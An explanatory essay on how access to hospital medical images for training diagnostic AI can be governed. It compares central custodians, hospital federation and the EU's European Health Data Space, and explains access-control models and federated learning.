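# Governing access to shared medical images for training diagnostic AI

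## Medical images, diagnostic AI and access control

Diagnostic AI is software that helps clinicians detect or classify disease in medical images such as X-rays, mammograms, computed tomography (CT) scans and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. Developers build it by machine learning. They run a program on many example images, usually labeled with the correct findings, and adjust the program until its output matches those findings. Most of the examples are scans that hospitals made to treat patients. Training software on them is a second purpose, and someone has to decide who may do so, on what terms and under whose supervision. Access control means the rules and software that enforce these decisions by specifying who may do what with which data.

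A data holder is the hospital or other institution that keeps the images and is responsible for them. A data user is the researcher, institution or company that uses them to train or test AI. One holder and one user can arrange access between themselves, but diagnostic AI usually needs images from several holders, which may have different rules and software and no shared authority over them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI support. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software sorted the mammograms into those for one reader and those for two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, against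 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. This rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI support is therefore very unlikely to be worse by more than the 20% margin in the trial's protocol, but the trial does not establish whether it reduces interval cancers.

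According to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity*, an earlier analysis of the same trial found a 44% cut in radiologists' workload, and the software was trained, validated and tested on more than 200,000 mammography scans. Someone had to release those scans, and although the trial is good evidence for the value of a well-trained system, it cannot show how the images used to develop one should be governed.

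### What an imaging study contains

Hospitals store radiology images in the DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) format. *A Secure Architecture for Standard Medical Imaging Repositories* (Lebre, Bastião and Costa, 2019) describes the format's hierarchy, in which a patient has one or more studies, a study has one or more series, and a series has one or more objects, typically single images. For example, a chest CT is one study. One of its series may show the lungs in thin slices and another may show them in thick slices, and a single visit to the scanner can produce hundreds of files.

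Each object is a list of attributes. One attribute holds the pixels, and the others hold information such as the patient's name and ID, the date, and the scanner's make and settings. People call these other attributes the DICOM header, although DICOM's *Key Concepts*, an explanatory page for the standard, notes that strictly there is no separate header, only the list. The patient ID is stored inside the file so that nobody can separate an X-ray from its patient by mistake. This is a nuisance for research, because anyone who copies the scan also copies the patient's identity.

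The radiologist's report accompanies the images, more often as prose than in a fixed structure. A label is separate from the report and gives the answer that a model should learn to produce, such as "nodule present" or an outline of the nodule on each slice (a segmentation). Clinical care rarely produces labels in usable form, so someone has to add them. Khosravi and Schweitzer (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in neuroradiology*, note that expert labelling is slow and costly for CT and MRI, where each patient has many images. Taking labels from the reports is cheaper but carries over the reports' mistakes. They cite an estimate that about 20% of radiology reports contain noticeable errors.

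Extracting labels from clinical reports has become much easier. *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (Flanders, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how large language models can now produce accurate, uniform labels from ordinary reports at scale, whereas each use previously needed a custom-trained language model. A team that asks for images therefore has good reason to ask for the reports too, and a report can reveal much more about a patient than an image of their lungs.

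### From the hospital archive to a training set

Scanners send their images to a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), from which radiologists retrieve them. The traditional archive serves a single organisation, whose authorised staff can see everything in it. Lebre and colleagues note that an archive may tie permissions to user profiles in its own viewing software, but those permissions do not apply to another program that connects through DICOM's standard search and retrieval services, which can then fetch every object in the archive. This gap matters more now that some regions run archives for several institutions and some hospitals rent cloud storage.

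To close this gap, Lebre and colleagues added permission checks to Dicoogle, an open-source archive. The checks increased the time to fetch an image from 42 to 103 milliseconds and the time to search from 21 to 65 milliseconds. The slowdown was large in relative terms but trivial in absolute terms, at least on their small test system, so computing time is a weak argument against checking permissions.

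Building a training set from archived studies starts with finding the right ones, and even a preliminary count of eligible patients can require access to medical records. *Unlocking the PACS DICOM Domain* (2020) describes a search at a hospital that had linked its archive to its clinical records. The system looked for heart-failure patients with weak pumping function and severe symptoms who also had a CT scan with "thorax" in its description, and it took 172 milliseconds to preview ten of them. It used heart-ultrasound reports, discharge letters and DICOM attributes, but not the pixels.

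De-identifying medical images takes more than deleting names from the header, because some images, such as ultrasounds, have patient details written into the picture itself. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (2019) describes removing identifiers from both the headers and the pictures of X-rays from a hospital archive. The database's creators kept the DICOM format because they expected algorithms built on it to transfer more easily to clinical practice. For the dataset in *A Real-world Dataset and Benchmark For Foundation Model Adaptation* (2023), staff anonymised the images before they left the hospitals, converted them to ordinary PNG files and checked each one by eye for leftover text. Labelling started only after these steps, with first labels from trainees, test results or an existing model, and senior specialists at the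 second stage.

Converting images to PNG removes a whole class of hidden identifiers, but it also discards the scanner settings, which a developer will want when trying to find out why a model fails on one hospital's scans. This loss seems to be common. Aiello, Esposito and colleagues (2021), in *How does DICOM support big data management?*, examined 100 public imaging databases and found that fewer than a third used DICOM to record meaningful information for managing the images. Of 12 public chest CT datasets for COVID-19 research, two were in DICOM.

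This process may produce either pseudonymised or anonymised data, which the law treats very differently. Pseudonymised data has codes in place of the direct identifiers, but someone with further information can still work out who the patient is. Data is anonymised if nobody can identify people from it by means reasonably likely to be used.

### Why one hospital is rarely enough

Suppose a university team wants to train a detector for lung nodules, small round spots on a chest CT that are usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer. The team could get its scans from one large hospital. The detector would then learn how lungs look on that hospital's scanners, but slice thickness, radiation dose and processing software all change how a five-millimetre nodule looks. Also, if the hospital scans its sickest patients on one machine, the model may learn to treat traces of that machine as a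 sign of disease, and no test on the same hospital's scans would expose the error.

Patients differ between hospitals as much as equipment does. Where tuberculosis is common, many people carry old scars that resemble tumours, and a detector trained on few such scars will raise false alarms. A single hospital also sees few examples of rare findings. If a type of nodule appears in one scan in 5,000, a hospital that makes 10,000 chest CTs a year will collect about two examples annually. Whatever scans the team trains on, a fair test requires scans from a hospital that contributed none of them.

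The supply of suitable datasets falls well short of this need. Flanders and colleagues judge that relatively few diverse, high-quality imaging datasets exist for training AI, and that fewer still include expert findings that others can reuse.

Adding more hospitals does not automatically make a model better, however. Khosravi and Schweitzer point out that when data stay at separate sites, researchers must struggle to harmonise them before any analysis. Not every tool needs outside images, either. *Standardizing DICOM annotation* (2025) reports on models that label the body part in an X-ray so that researchers can find images more easily. The models were trained on about 20,000 X-rays from University Hospital Schleswig-Holstein in Germany. A hospital's own images may well be enough to train a tool that sorts its own archive. The nodule detector is for use elsewhere, so the team writes to hospitals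 A, B and C.

### One request, three models of access control

When a doctoral student on the team logs in to Hospital A's system, authentication verifies that she is who she says she is, which her university can vouch for. Authorisation is the decision whether she may open, copy or analyse a given scan. The *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* (2014), written for US federal agencies by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners, strictly separates the two. This separation is right because even a flawless identity check does not establish whether a doctoral student should have 4,000 chest CTs.

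Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles and roles to people. *Access Control Management for Computer-Aided Diagnosis Systems using Blockchain* (Samaniego, Hosseinzadeh Kassani et al., 2020) gives the example of an oncologist who may see a patient's MRI and CT scans and a nurse who may see only descriptive information. For the nodule request, Hospital A could create the role "external researcher", allow it to read de-identified chest CTs, and assign it to each member of the team. This is easy to understand and to check, but the role doesn't specify a project, purpose or end date. To include those, the hospital would need one role for outside researchers on the nodule project until December, another for the next project, and more for each project after that, a problem known as role explosion. Each hospital must also register outside researchers in advance, so five researchers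 at three hospitals would require fifteen registrations, and fifteen cancellations when the project ends.

Rule-based access control grants or denies access based on the conditions of the request. The term has no agreed definition; Samaniego and colleagues use it for rules that depend on external facts such as the time or the user's location. Hospital B might allow research downloads only from the university's network and only between January and December. These rules would enforce the end date but not distinguish the nodule team from any other group on the same network, so institutions tend to combine such rules with roles.

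Attribute-based access control decides each request when it is made, based on properties of the user, the data, the purpose and the circumstances. Hospital C could write a single policy that permits reading if the user belongs to an approved project and has current data-protection training, the scan is a de-identified chest CT, the patient has not refused research use, the stated purpose is nodule detection and the project has not expired. When a sixth researcher joins, the university records her attributes and she gains access without any change to the policy. NIST lists the ability to accommodate unexpected outside users as one of the method's main benefits, and treats role-based control as a special case in which the only attribute is the role.

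This flexibility makes every decision depend on the accuracy of the attributes behind it, many of which other organisations supply. Hospital C has to trust the university that the student's training is current. The student's declared purpose is even less reliable, because the software can compare it with the purpose that the hospital approved but cannot observe what she does with the scans afterwards. It also becomes hard to determine in advance who can access a particular scan. NIST warns that this may require simulating a request from every known user.

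### Who has the authority to write the rules

According to Samaniego and colleagues, all three models share a need for an authority, someone who must create the roles, write the rules or define the attributes. In practice, this authority is usually an administrator account that can grant or revoke anyone's permissions, which they call the superuser. They argue that if somebody corrupts that account, nobody can trust the permissions it has granted.

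Within one hospital, management settles the question of authority by appointing someone, but the question is harder among three hospitals, which may use different terms and standards. Hospital A may call the student an "external researcher" and Hospital B a "visiting investigator". Hospital A may consider a scan de-identified once the header is clean, while Hospital C insists that someone inspect the pixels. NIST discusses the same difficulty with job titles and concludes that organisations must standardise their terms or keep a table of equivalents, which "should be managed by a central authority". It adds that objects under shared control should follow the most restrictive of the applicable policies. Otherwise, if a patient moved from Hospital A to Hospital B and both archives hold the same CT, someone refused access by A could obtain the scan from B under its laxer rules.

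Federal agencies have a government above them that can set up such an authority, but hospitals A, B and C may have no equivalent. If A accepts company partners, B admits only universities and C requires new consent from every patient, the most restrictive policy combines B's and C's conditions, and A doesn't have to accept it. The hospitals can negotiate a joint rule, create a body and agree to follow its decisions, or keep their own rules and have the team apply to each hospital separately.

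Samaniego and colleagues go further and hold that research among several institutions "demands distributed access management". Their argument shows only that someone must write the rules and that using a single unrestricted account to do it is dangerous. A data access committee, which reviews requests to use data and approves or refuses them, could write rules for all three hospitals with members from each. The hospitals could also require two people to approve any change that an administrator makes. They could centralise authority over shared vocabulary, which is much more limited than authority over who receives scans, and keep the latter themselves.

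### Where images sit, who decides and who keeps the record

Institutions can choose separately where images are stored, who decides on access, and who keeps the access log, which records who used which data, when, and under what permission. Arguments about "centralised" and "distributed" systems often treat these three choices as one.

The nodule request shows that these can vary independently. The three hospitals could copy their scans to one university server while each kept a veto over every request for its own patients' images. They could also keep every scan on site and let one joint committee decide for all of them. Federated learning, which trains one model across sites by exchanging model updates while the images stay where they are, determines only where the images are stored, not the other two. Even a single decision can be split between places. In the systems that NIST describes,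 one component computes whether to permit a request and another, possibly in a different organisation, enforces the result.

The access log can also be stored anywhere. The archive extension that Lebre and colleagues built records the user, time, operation and network address of each access attempt, including refused ones. Each hospital might keep such a log privately, send a copy to a common body, or write entries to a ledger that all three hold. Who can read the log, and who could alter it unnoticed, depends on where the log is kept and very little on where the scans are.

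### Consent, privacy and accountability

Any arrangement must address three concerns besides usefulness. One is consent, a patient's agreement to a particular use of their data. Khosravi and Schweitzer explain that ethics committees generally waive explicit consent for studies of existing scans because the patients undergo no extra procedure. The patients in the Schleswig-Holstein study, however, had given broad consent. The legal rules vary by country.

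In this setting, privacy means that people with no proper reason to know cannot learn who a patient is or what is wrong with them. Removing the patient's name may not be enough, because software can reconstruct a recognisable face from a detailed head scan. The law also has its own tests for when a person counts as identifiable.

Accountability means that data users must answer for what they did and that someone can act on the answer. It depends on records, which some laws require. NIST cautions that a system can lose accountability altogether if it decides whether to grant access based on attributes without recording which user made the request.

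There are four competing positions on who should control access to shared medical images. Some people favor a custodian, a single body that would administer access to images from several data holders and be accountable for doing so properly. Supporters of federation want institutions to keep their own data, make their own access decisions and connect through shared services and rules. Advocates of a consortium blockchain want a closed group of institutions to control permissions and records together, so that no member alone holds the administrator account. Each institution would keep a copy of the ledger, and the group would jointly validate each new entry. Under patient control, patients would decide for themselves and could grant, limit or withdraw permission for each use of their images.

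## The case for one accountable custodian

Hospitals A, B and C could settle most of their disagreements over the nodule request by handing the decision to a separate custodian. The custodian would write one policy, offer one application form and use one staff to review applications. The team making the request would get a single answer, and a patient who suspected misuse would know where to complain.

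Much of the case for a single custodian rests on how badly access can work when each data holder decides separately. *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* (2026), which draws largely on Dutch experience, reports that researchers face different committees and fees at each data holder and often wait many months for approval. In New Zealand, a team following up the families of women in two clinical trials asked eight public agencies for records on 859 people, all of whom had consented. According to *Time and cost of linking administrative datasets for outcomes assessment* (2025), each agency had its own procedure, and the team made 23 requests to obtain 13 datasets. Seven agencies agreed, but the Ministry of Social Development declined because it lacked the capacity. These were administrative records rather than scans, but a team that needs scans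 from eight hospitals could also be refused by one that lacks the capacity.

Refusals are also weaker when hospitals decide separately. If Hospital A turns away a company with a vague purpose, the company can try B and then C, and it needs only one of them to approve the request carelessly. A single custodian's refusal would cover all three.

Security is another argument for a single custodian, because traditional archives do little to restrict outside programs. A custodian could hire specialists to build one well-guarded system for outside users, so that three hospitals would not each have to build their own. The hospitals would still have to protect their own archives, because their doctors need them every day.

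### Two proposals from radiology

In *The ethical adoption of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Mudgal and Das (2019) object that individual National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals in England, had struck inconsistent deals over patient data. The Royal Free trust in London gave data to DeepMind in exchange for five years' free use of an app, while a trust in Oxford took a £5 million stake in the company Drayson. They argue that such deals create an unstable market and put patients' data at risk. They want a single national point of contact to set policy and arrange deals, and a single large repository of health images for developing and testing AI. They expected NHSX, a government unit launched in 2019, to become the accountable body.

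The argument from accountability supports having a national negotiator, but the negotiator could act for hospitals that keep their own scans. The repository therefore needs a separate justification, such as the convenience of preparing all the images the same way.

Walsh, Stogiannos and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI practice and AI education are central to AI implementation*, drew on 19 papers about AI ethics in European medical imaging. They write that sharing data through one platform could create "a single point of data sharing policies and accountability". They recommend federated learning in the same paragraph, so they evidently see no conflict between setting policy centrally and leaving images where they are. Mudgal and Das suggest using blockchain to keep audit trails that nobody can alter.

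Neither work tests whether a central platform makes anyone more accountable. Walsh and colleagues discuss the idea in one sentence, and Mudgal and Das were writing about a body that had just opened. Legislators have since worked out the details.

### The European Health Data Space

In February 2025 the European Union adopted Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS). The regulation covers access to records for treatment and secondary use for other purposes, such as research. Health data access bodies make the decisions on secondary use. Each member state must designate at least one public body for this role, and name a coordinator if it designates several. Finland has had a comparable permit authority, Findata, under a 2019 law. According to ICT&health's *Finnish success formula for secure data sharing in healthcare*, the Finnish system inspired the European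 one, and researchers have used data accessed through Findata to develop a method for recognising strokes quickly.

The regulation covers data from electronic health records and medical devices, including hospital scans. It explicitly permits training and testing AI as part of scientific research that contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care and medical products. Both companies and universities may apply for access. Nobody may use the data for advertising, setting insurance premiums or making decisions that harm the people concerned.

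### From the catalogue to a permit

Suppose the nodule team applies in 2030, and that Hospitals A and B are in one member state and C in another. The team starts with a public catalogue. Data holders have to describe their datasets and check the descriptions at least once a year, and the national catalogues feed into a European one. Datasets collected with public funding must also carry a quality label, which covers areas including completeness, checks for bias and how well the patients represent the population. A developer worried about differences between scanners will find the catalogue useful only if the descriptions are detailed enough to show them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on draft implementing regulation on minimum metadata elements* (2026) records that the European Commission, the EU's executive, consulted on the minimum contents of these descriptions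 from 14 April to 12 May 2026.

Under Article 67 of the regulation, the team submits one application even though two countries are involved. The team must name everyone who would have access, explain the purpose and expected benefit, specify the scans, describe its safeguards, and state how long it needs the data and what computing resources it needs. Access bodies provide anonymised data whenever that is enough for the purpose. If the team wants pseudonymised scans, perhaps so that it can add later scans of the same patients, it must show that anonymised ones would not be enough. Applicants from outside the European Economic Area qualify only if their country gives EU applicants reciprocal access or has joined the European system, according to a briefing by the advocacy group KEI (2026).

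The next steps come partly from the regulation and partly from guidance. *Guideline for health data access bodies on the procedures and formats* (Juuti, Amorim and colleagues, 2026) is a non-binding document written for TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project in which national authorities and research institutes prepare for the EHDS. It explains that the access body must publish each application promptly on arrival, leaving out confidential details. It also recommends checking that the application is complete before considering the project's merits. Access bodies might aim to finish this check in five to ten working days. The applicant then has up to four weeks to supply anything missing.

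The access body has three months to decide on a complete application, and can take three more if the case is complex or it has too many applications. It must establish that the purpose is permitted, that the team needs all the scans it asks for, and that the team has the right expertise and adequate safeguards. It must refuse any application that fails one of these requirements, which gives advocates of a custodian the uniform refusal they want, at least within one country.

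Before deciding, the access body must also tell the team what the data will cost. The regulation requires fees to be proportionate to costs, which may include the hospitals' costs, but it sets no prices. Countries may charge university researchers less. The team can withdraw at this point and pay only for the work already done. If it receives a permit, it has 28 days to accept.

The permit specifies the data, purpose, people and duration. It can last up to ten years and be extended once, by up to ten more. According to Juuti and colleagues, the team could replace a member through a simple amendment but would need a new permit for new datasets or a new purpose. If the nodule researchers wanted to look for signs of heart disease in the same chest CTs, they would have to apply again.

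### From the permit to a trained model

After the team accepts, the access body asks the hospitals for the scans. The hospitals have three months to deliver them, or six in justified cases. The access body then checks that the hospitals have sent nothing beyond what the permit covers, combines the data, and removes or replaces the identifiers. It normally has two months to make the result available.

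These limits add up to eight months between a complete application and the first day of work, or fourteen if everyone uses the full extensions. Neither figure includes the 28 days for acceptance or the time the access body spends waiting for the applicant to answer questions, which pauses the assessment period.

The team works on the scans in a secure processing environment and never receives its own copy. This is a monitored computing system where approved users can analyse data but exports are blocked or checked. Only people named in the permit may enter, each under an individual identity, and the system records their activity. The access body reviews every request to take something out and may release only non-personal data. Reviewing a table of averages should be routine. The nodule team's request will be much harder to review because it wants to take out a trained model, and the reviewer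 will have to judge whether anyone could extract information about patients from it. The operators must delete the scans within six months of the permit's expiry.

TEHDAS2's *Technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* (2026) describes these systems in more detail. According to TEHDAS2, it separates the minimum requirements for a stand-alone environment from a longer-term target that would let users analyse data across several environments, known as federated computing. The document is not binding either, but TEHDAS2 intends it to inform the Commission's binding rules.

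### Penalties and liability

If the team breaks the rules, the access body can revoke the permit, stop the work and exclude the team from EHDS data for up to five years. The regulation allows fines of up to €20 million, or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, for using data for a prohibited purpose, taking personal data out of the secure environment or trying to re-identify patients. For lesser infringements, such as processing data outside the terms of the permit, the maximum is €10 million or 2% of turnover. Access bodies must notify each other of revocations and exclusions through a shared IT tool, so that a team excluded in one country cannot apply in another unnoticed.

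These powers may not apply uniformly. Each country can decide whether, and how much, its access bodies may fine public institutions, so a company and a state university could face different consequences for the same act. The Commission's guidelines on enforcement measures are not due until March 2032, three years after access bodies gain these powers.

Having one custodian also may not give patients one body to sue. European data-protection law gives the main responsibility for personal data to a controller, who decides why and how to process them, and less to a processor, who acts on the controller's behalf. Under the EHDS, the hospital is the controller when it hands over the scans, and the access body is the controller when it prepares them. Once the team starts training its model, the team is the controller and the access body is its processor. Patients have a right to compensation for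 damage and can complain to the access body, but anyone who sues may first have to find out at which stage things went wrong.

### What applies now and what starts later

The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but its duties take effect in stages. As of December 2026, hospitals do not yet have to supply scans under this procedure, and data users cannot get permits through it.

| Date | What changes for secondary use |
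|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Member states must have named their access bodies and national contact points. The Commission must have adopted the application and permit templates and the requirements for secure environments, dataset descriptions and the cross-border network. |
| 26 March 2029 | The main rules begin to apply, including hospitals' duty to supply data, the permit procedure, fines and patients' right to opt out. |
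| 26 March 2031 | The duty to supply extends to further categories, including genetic data and data from clinical trials and research cohorts. |
| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU and international organisations can join the network. |

Scans from ordinary care therefore become available two years before scans from clinical trials. The delay matters to developers because trial scans often come with more careful labels and follow-up.

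In preparation, the European Commission (2026) has issued an implementing regulation on the EHDS Board, where member states and the Commission coordinate how they apply the rules. The Commission also invited comments from 1 to 29 September 2026 on draft rules for the cross-border network and the shared enforcement tool (Europalov, 2026).

### Central decisions without a central archive

The EHDS adopts the central decision-maker that Mudgal and Das wanted but not their single repository. Hospitals keep their archives and supply an extract for each approved project. HealthData@EU, the network that links the countries, transmits applications and catalogue information but no datasets of patients' health data, according to *Technical specifications for Health Data Access Bodies on the implementation* (Sylla, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), another TEHDAS2 document.

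An extract may not have to leave the hospital. Member states can designate a hospital as a trusted data holder if it has a suitable secure environment and enough expertise to assess applications. When a request concerns only that hospital's data, the hospital can assess it and propose a decision within two months. The access body then has two months to decide and need not follow the proposal. After approval, the hospital prepares the scans and gives the team access in its own environment. The scans stay at the hospital, as advocates of federation want, but a central body still decides who can use them.

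Hospitals do lose their veto. They can identify trade secrets and appeal decisions, and Juuti and colleagues encourage access bodies to ask hospitals whether an extraction is feasible. But a hospital cannot refuse to supply scans merely because it dislikes a project that meets the legal requirements. If it obstructs the request or misses the deadline, the access body can fine it for each day of delay.

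Authority remains divided between countries. One access body would decide for Hospitals A and B and another for C. They may recognise each other's permits but do not have to. The two bodies could also make different demands of the team. *User journeys in cross-European secondary use of health data* (2025), which reports on a pilot of the EHDS, found that authorities in Norway and France both wanted researchers to use less data. The Norwegians focused on how detailed each variable was, and the French on reducing the number of people. A team subject to two such policies could end up with coarse data on many patients from one country and detailed data on few from the other, which would be awkward to train on.

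### Delay

Critics of central permits often point to Finland. *European health regulations reduce registry-based research* cites a 2021 survey of 430 doctors, in which 79% said permits had become more complex to obtain and 55% said research projects had been delayed. The survey recorded impressions and cannot separate the effect of a central authority from that of the other rules introduced with it. Finland's centralisation is also partial, because university hospitals kept the right to issue permits for studies that use only their own data. The University of Eastern Finland's *Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data* directs researchers to Findata, the central authority, for data from the national Kanta services, private providers and certain public bodies. Some of the doctors may therefore have been unhappy with permits that Findata did not handle.

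Decisions were quicker in 2024, but still not fast. Quantify Research's *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025), a consultancy's summary of Findata's annual review, gives a median of 82 days for a decision that year, with the fastest taking ten. Findata made 340 decisions, of which 114 granted new permits and 183 amended existing ones. If the median covers both kinds, applicants for new permits may well have waited longer than 82 days for a decision, before the further wait for the data.

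Delays also occur outside central bodies. *The European Health Data Space in communicable diseases surveillance* (2025) reports on a pilot in which approval and access took between one and twelve months, depending on the institution. In France, two committees assessed the request one after the other, which significantly delayed approval. In Croatia, a single board approved it in under six months. This gives some support to the idea that fewer successive approvals save time, but the comparison covers only a handful of institutions that differed in many other ways. None of these studies tested the same request for scans with both a central body and separate hospitals, so they do not establish which is faster.

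Staffing may matter more than the number of committees. The European Patients' Forum (EPF, 2026) expects access bodies to face a huge rise in applications and is particularly concerned about smaller member states with few administrative and technical resources. An understaffed access body could delay every project in the country, while an understaffed hospital delays only requests for its own scans.

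Finland has sought to let researchers bypass its central office. *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*, an account by the law firm Dittmar & Indrenius, describes changes that would let them apply to public data controllers separately and choose the most efficient route. This should shorten queues, but it gives up part of the purpose of a single custodian, because researchers who can choose the quicker office may also be able to choose the more lenient one.

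### One body's judgement

Access bodies must apply broad terms such as "public interest" to particular projects. EPF warns that interpretations of this term may vary between disciplines, countries and periods, and asks for European guidance with practical criteria and examples. A lung nodule detector would probably qualify under any interpretation, but a commercial tool that ranks patients by expected treatment cost might qualify in one country and be rejected in another.

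A single decision-maker can also be consistently wrong. If Hospital A wrongly approves a project, Hospitals B and C may still catch the error, but an access body that makes the same mistake opens every archive the permit covers. An unjustified refusal also applies to all of them. Juuti and colleagues admit that access bodies cannot be expert in every dataset or research subject, and recommend that they talk to data holders, who have no duty to take part in the assessment. If nobody from Hospital B mentions that it keeps only thick CT slices, the access body may approve a request for scans that are useless for finding small nodules.

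The regulation provides some ways to correct bad decisions. Access bodies must publish their permits and refusals, with reasons, within 30 working days. This lets outsiders compare how different bodies treat similar requests, which is rarely possible when each hospital decides in private. Applicants, users and hospitals can appeal, and patients can complain if a decision harms their rights or interests. But a disappointed applicant is much more likely to challenge a decision than a patient, who may not know that a project is using their scan.

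### Concentrated power

An access body decides who gets data, prepares the data, provides the secure environment, checks what leaves it, charges fees and punishes breaches of the rules. It therefore supervises work it has approved, which gives it an interest in not discovering that the approval was a mistake. Its staff, or anyone who takes over one of their accounts, may also be able to reach data from many hospitals at once. This is the administrator-account problem that Samaniego and colleagues described, but on a national scale. Data breaches do happen at central institutions, including UK Biobank, a large British research database.

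The regulation is meant to limit this power by dividing it. Member states must prevent conflicts of interest between the parts of an access body that assess applications, prepare data and run secure environments, for example by separating them. They can also give these tasks to different bodies. Third parties must take part in auditing the secure environments, and data-protection authorities keep their powers over personal data, including the power to enforce the opt-out. Every two years, the access body must publish a report with the number of permits and refusals, the fines it imposed, audit results and the average time from application to access.

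Whether these safeguards work will depend on how the countries implement them. The regulation permits either separate departments under one director or separate institutions, which offer more protection. Further separation would make abuse harder but would also bring back some of the hand-offs between offices that a custodian is meant to remove.

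## The case for hospitals keeping their images and deciding on access

Under federation, hospitals A, B and C would each decide on the nodule request for their own scans. The main argument for this is that a hospital has to answer for its scans anyway. Under European data-protection law it is the controller of its patients' records, and patients who suspect misuse will probably complain to the hospital that scanned them. If an outside body decides, the hospital can be blamed for a project it would have refused, whereas under federation the people who approve a project also have to defend it. This can make them too cautious, because a leak would hurt the hospital while a good detector would mostly benefit others. *Building trust and privacy in cross-border health data sharing* (Martínez Martínez, de Marco and colleagues, 2026) favours federation but lists defensive ethics committees and data-protection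 officers among the obstacles to imaging research in Europe.

Hospitals also know things that an outside reviewer would have to ask about. Hospital B's staff know that their archive keeps only thick CT slices, and Hospital C's radiologists know how many of their patients have old tuberculosis scars. Hospitals know the local law too, which can differ even within the EU because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets each member state add its own rules on health research. Martínez Martínez and colleagues report that most countries require explicit consent for research on pseudonymised data, with Spain among the few exceptions. A dataset can also carry its own restrictions, such as a consent form that covers only certain research areas or a list of patients who have opted out, and the hospital is the natural place to look for them.

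A hospital that keeps its scans can also withdraw them later by disconnecting, after which nobody outside can use them. If it had sent copies away, it would depend on every recipient to delete them, and each copy would be another archive to guard. However, withdrawing the scans does not remove what a model has already learned from them, and the updates that hospitals exchange during training can leak information about the images.

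### Training one model at three hospitals

These advantages would matter little if researchers could train on only one hospital's scans at a time. Federated learning lets them train a model on scans from several hospitals while each hospital keeps its own. *Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025) identifies imaging as the most common use of federated learning in the medical literature.

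A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. In federated learning, a central server sends the same starting model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own scans and returns the adjusted parameters, or just the changes, to the server. The server combines them into a new model and sends it out for another round, repeating the process until the model stops improving.

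The standard way to combine the results is a weighted average, known as federated averaging. If hospital 1 has n₁ scans and its local training gives a parameter the value w₁, and likewise for the others, the new value for three hospitals is:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

With more hospitals, the sums simply get longer. The server does the same calculation for every parameter in the model, often millions of them. Suppose that one parameter of the nodule detector starts the round at 0.50 and the hospitals return these values:

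| Hospital | Scans | Value after local training | Share of all scans | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.30 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.12 |
| C | 2,000 | 0.90 | 20% | 0.18 |
| All three | 10,000 | | 100% | 0.60 |

The next round starts from 0.60. A plain average would have given 0.63, because it counts Hospital C as heavily as Hospital A.

Hospital C's scans changed the parameter a lot, perhaps because of the tuberculosis scars, but after weighting, the joint model had exactly the value that Hospital A's scans alone would have produced. A detector trained this way could work well on average and still raise false alarms at Hospital C. Researchers are still looking for better ways to combine updates, and *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (2025) reports on a competition on this problem.

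If Hospital C had withdrawn before this round, the average would have been 0.525. If it withdraws afterwards, the server averages only the values from A and B in later rounds, but those rounds start from a value that C helped to set.

### How well federated models perform

Two early studies showed that federated learning could work on a large scale. In one, *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, Dayan and colleagues (2021) used data from 20 institutions around the world to train EXAM, a model that uses chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen a patient will need. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. EXAM's AUC averaged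 more than 0.92 for predictions one and three days ahead, and its average across the sites was 16% better than that of models trained at single sites.

Pati and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, report on the FeTS study of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They trained a model to outline the tumour on MRI scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Its outlines were better than those of a model trained on public data, by 33% for the part of the tumour that surgeons could target and by 23% for the whole tumour. Glioblastoma is too rare for any single hospital to have assembled so many cases.

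Both studies compared a federated model with models trained on less data, so their headline results don't show how federation compares with pooling the same scans in one place. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of 160 articles, covering 8,149 direct comparisons involving decentralised models, a group that includes federated ones. Centralised training did better in 78% of the comparisons on measures that depend on a cut-off, such as accuracy, but in only 51% on measures of ranking, such as the AUC. Where both kinds of model were good enough for clinical use, the median difference was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. The decentralised models' weakness with cut-offs is unsurprising when hospitals differ, because a score that suggests cancer at Hospital A may be ordinary at Hospital C.

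Decentralised models were more accurate than models trained at a single site in 83% of comparisons. The median gains ranged from 7.6 to 27 percentage points where the single-site model had not been clinically useful. Garcia-Dias and colleagues argue that this comparison matters more in practice because the law or a contract often rules out pooling. Their argument is good for hospitals that cannot pool their scans, but weaker where a lawful custodian can combine them in a secure processing environment, as access bodies in the EU are due to do from 2029.

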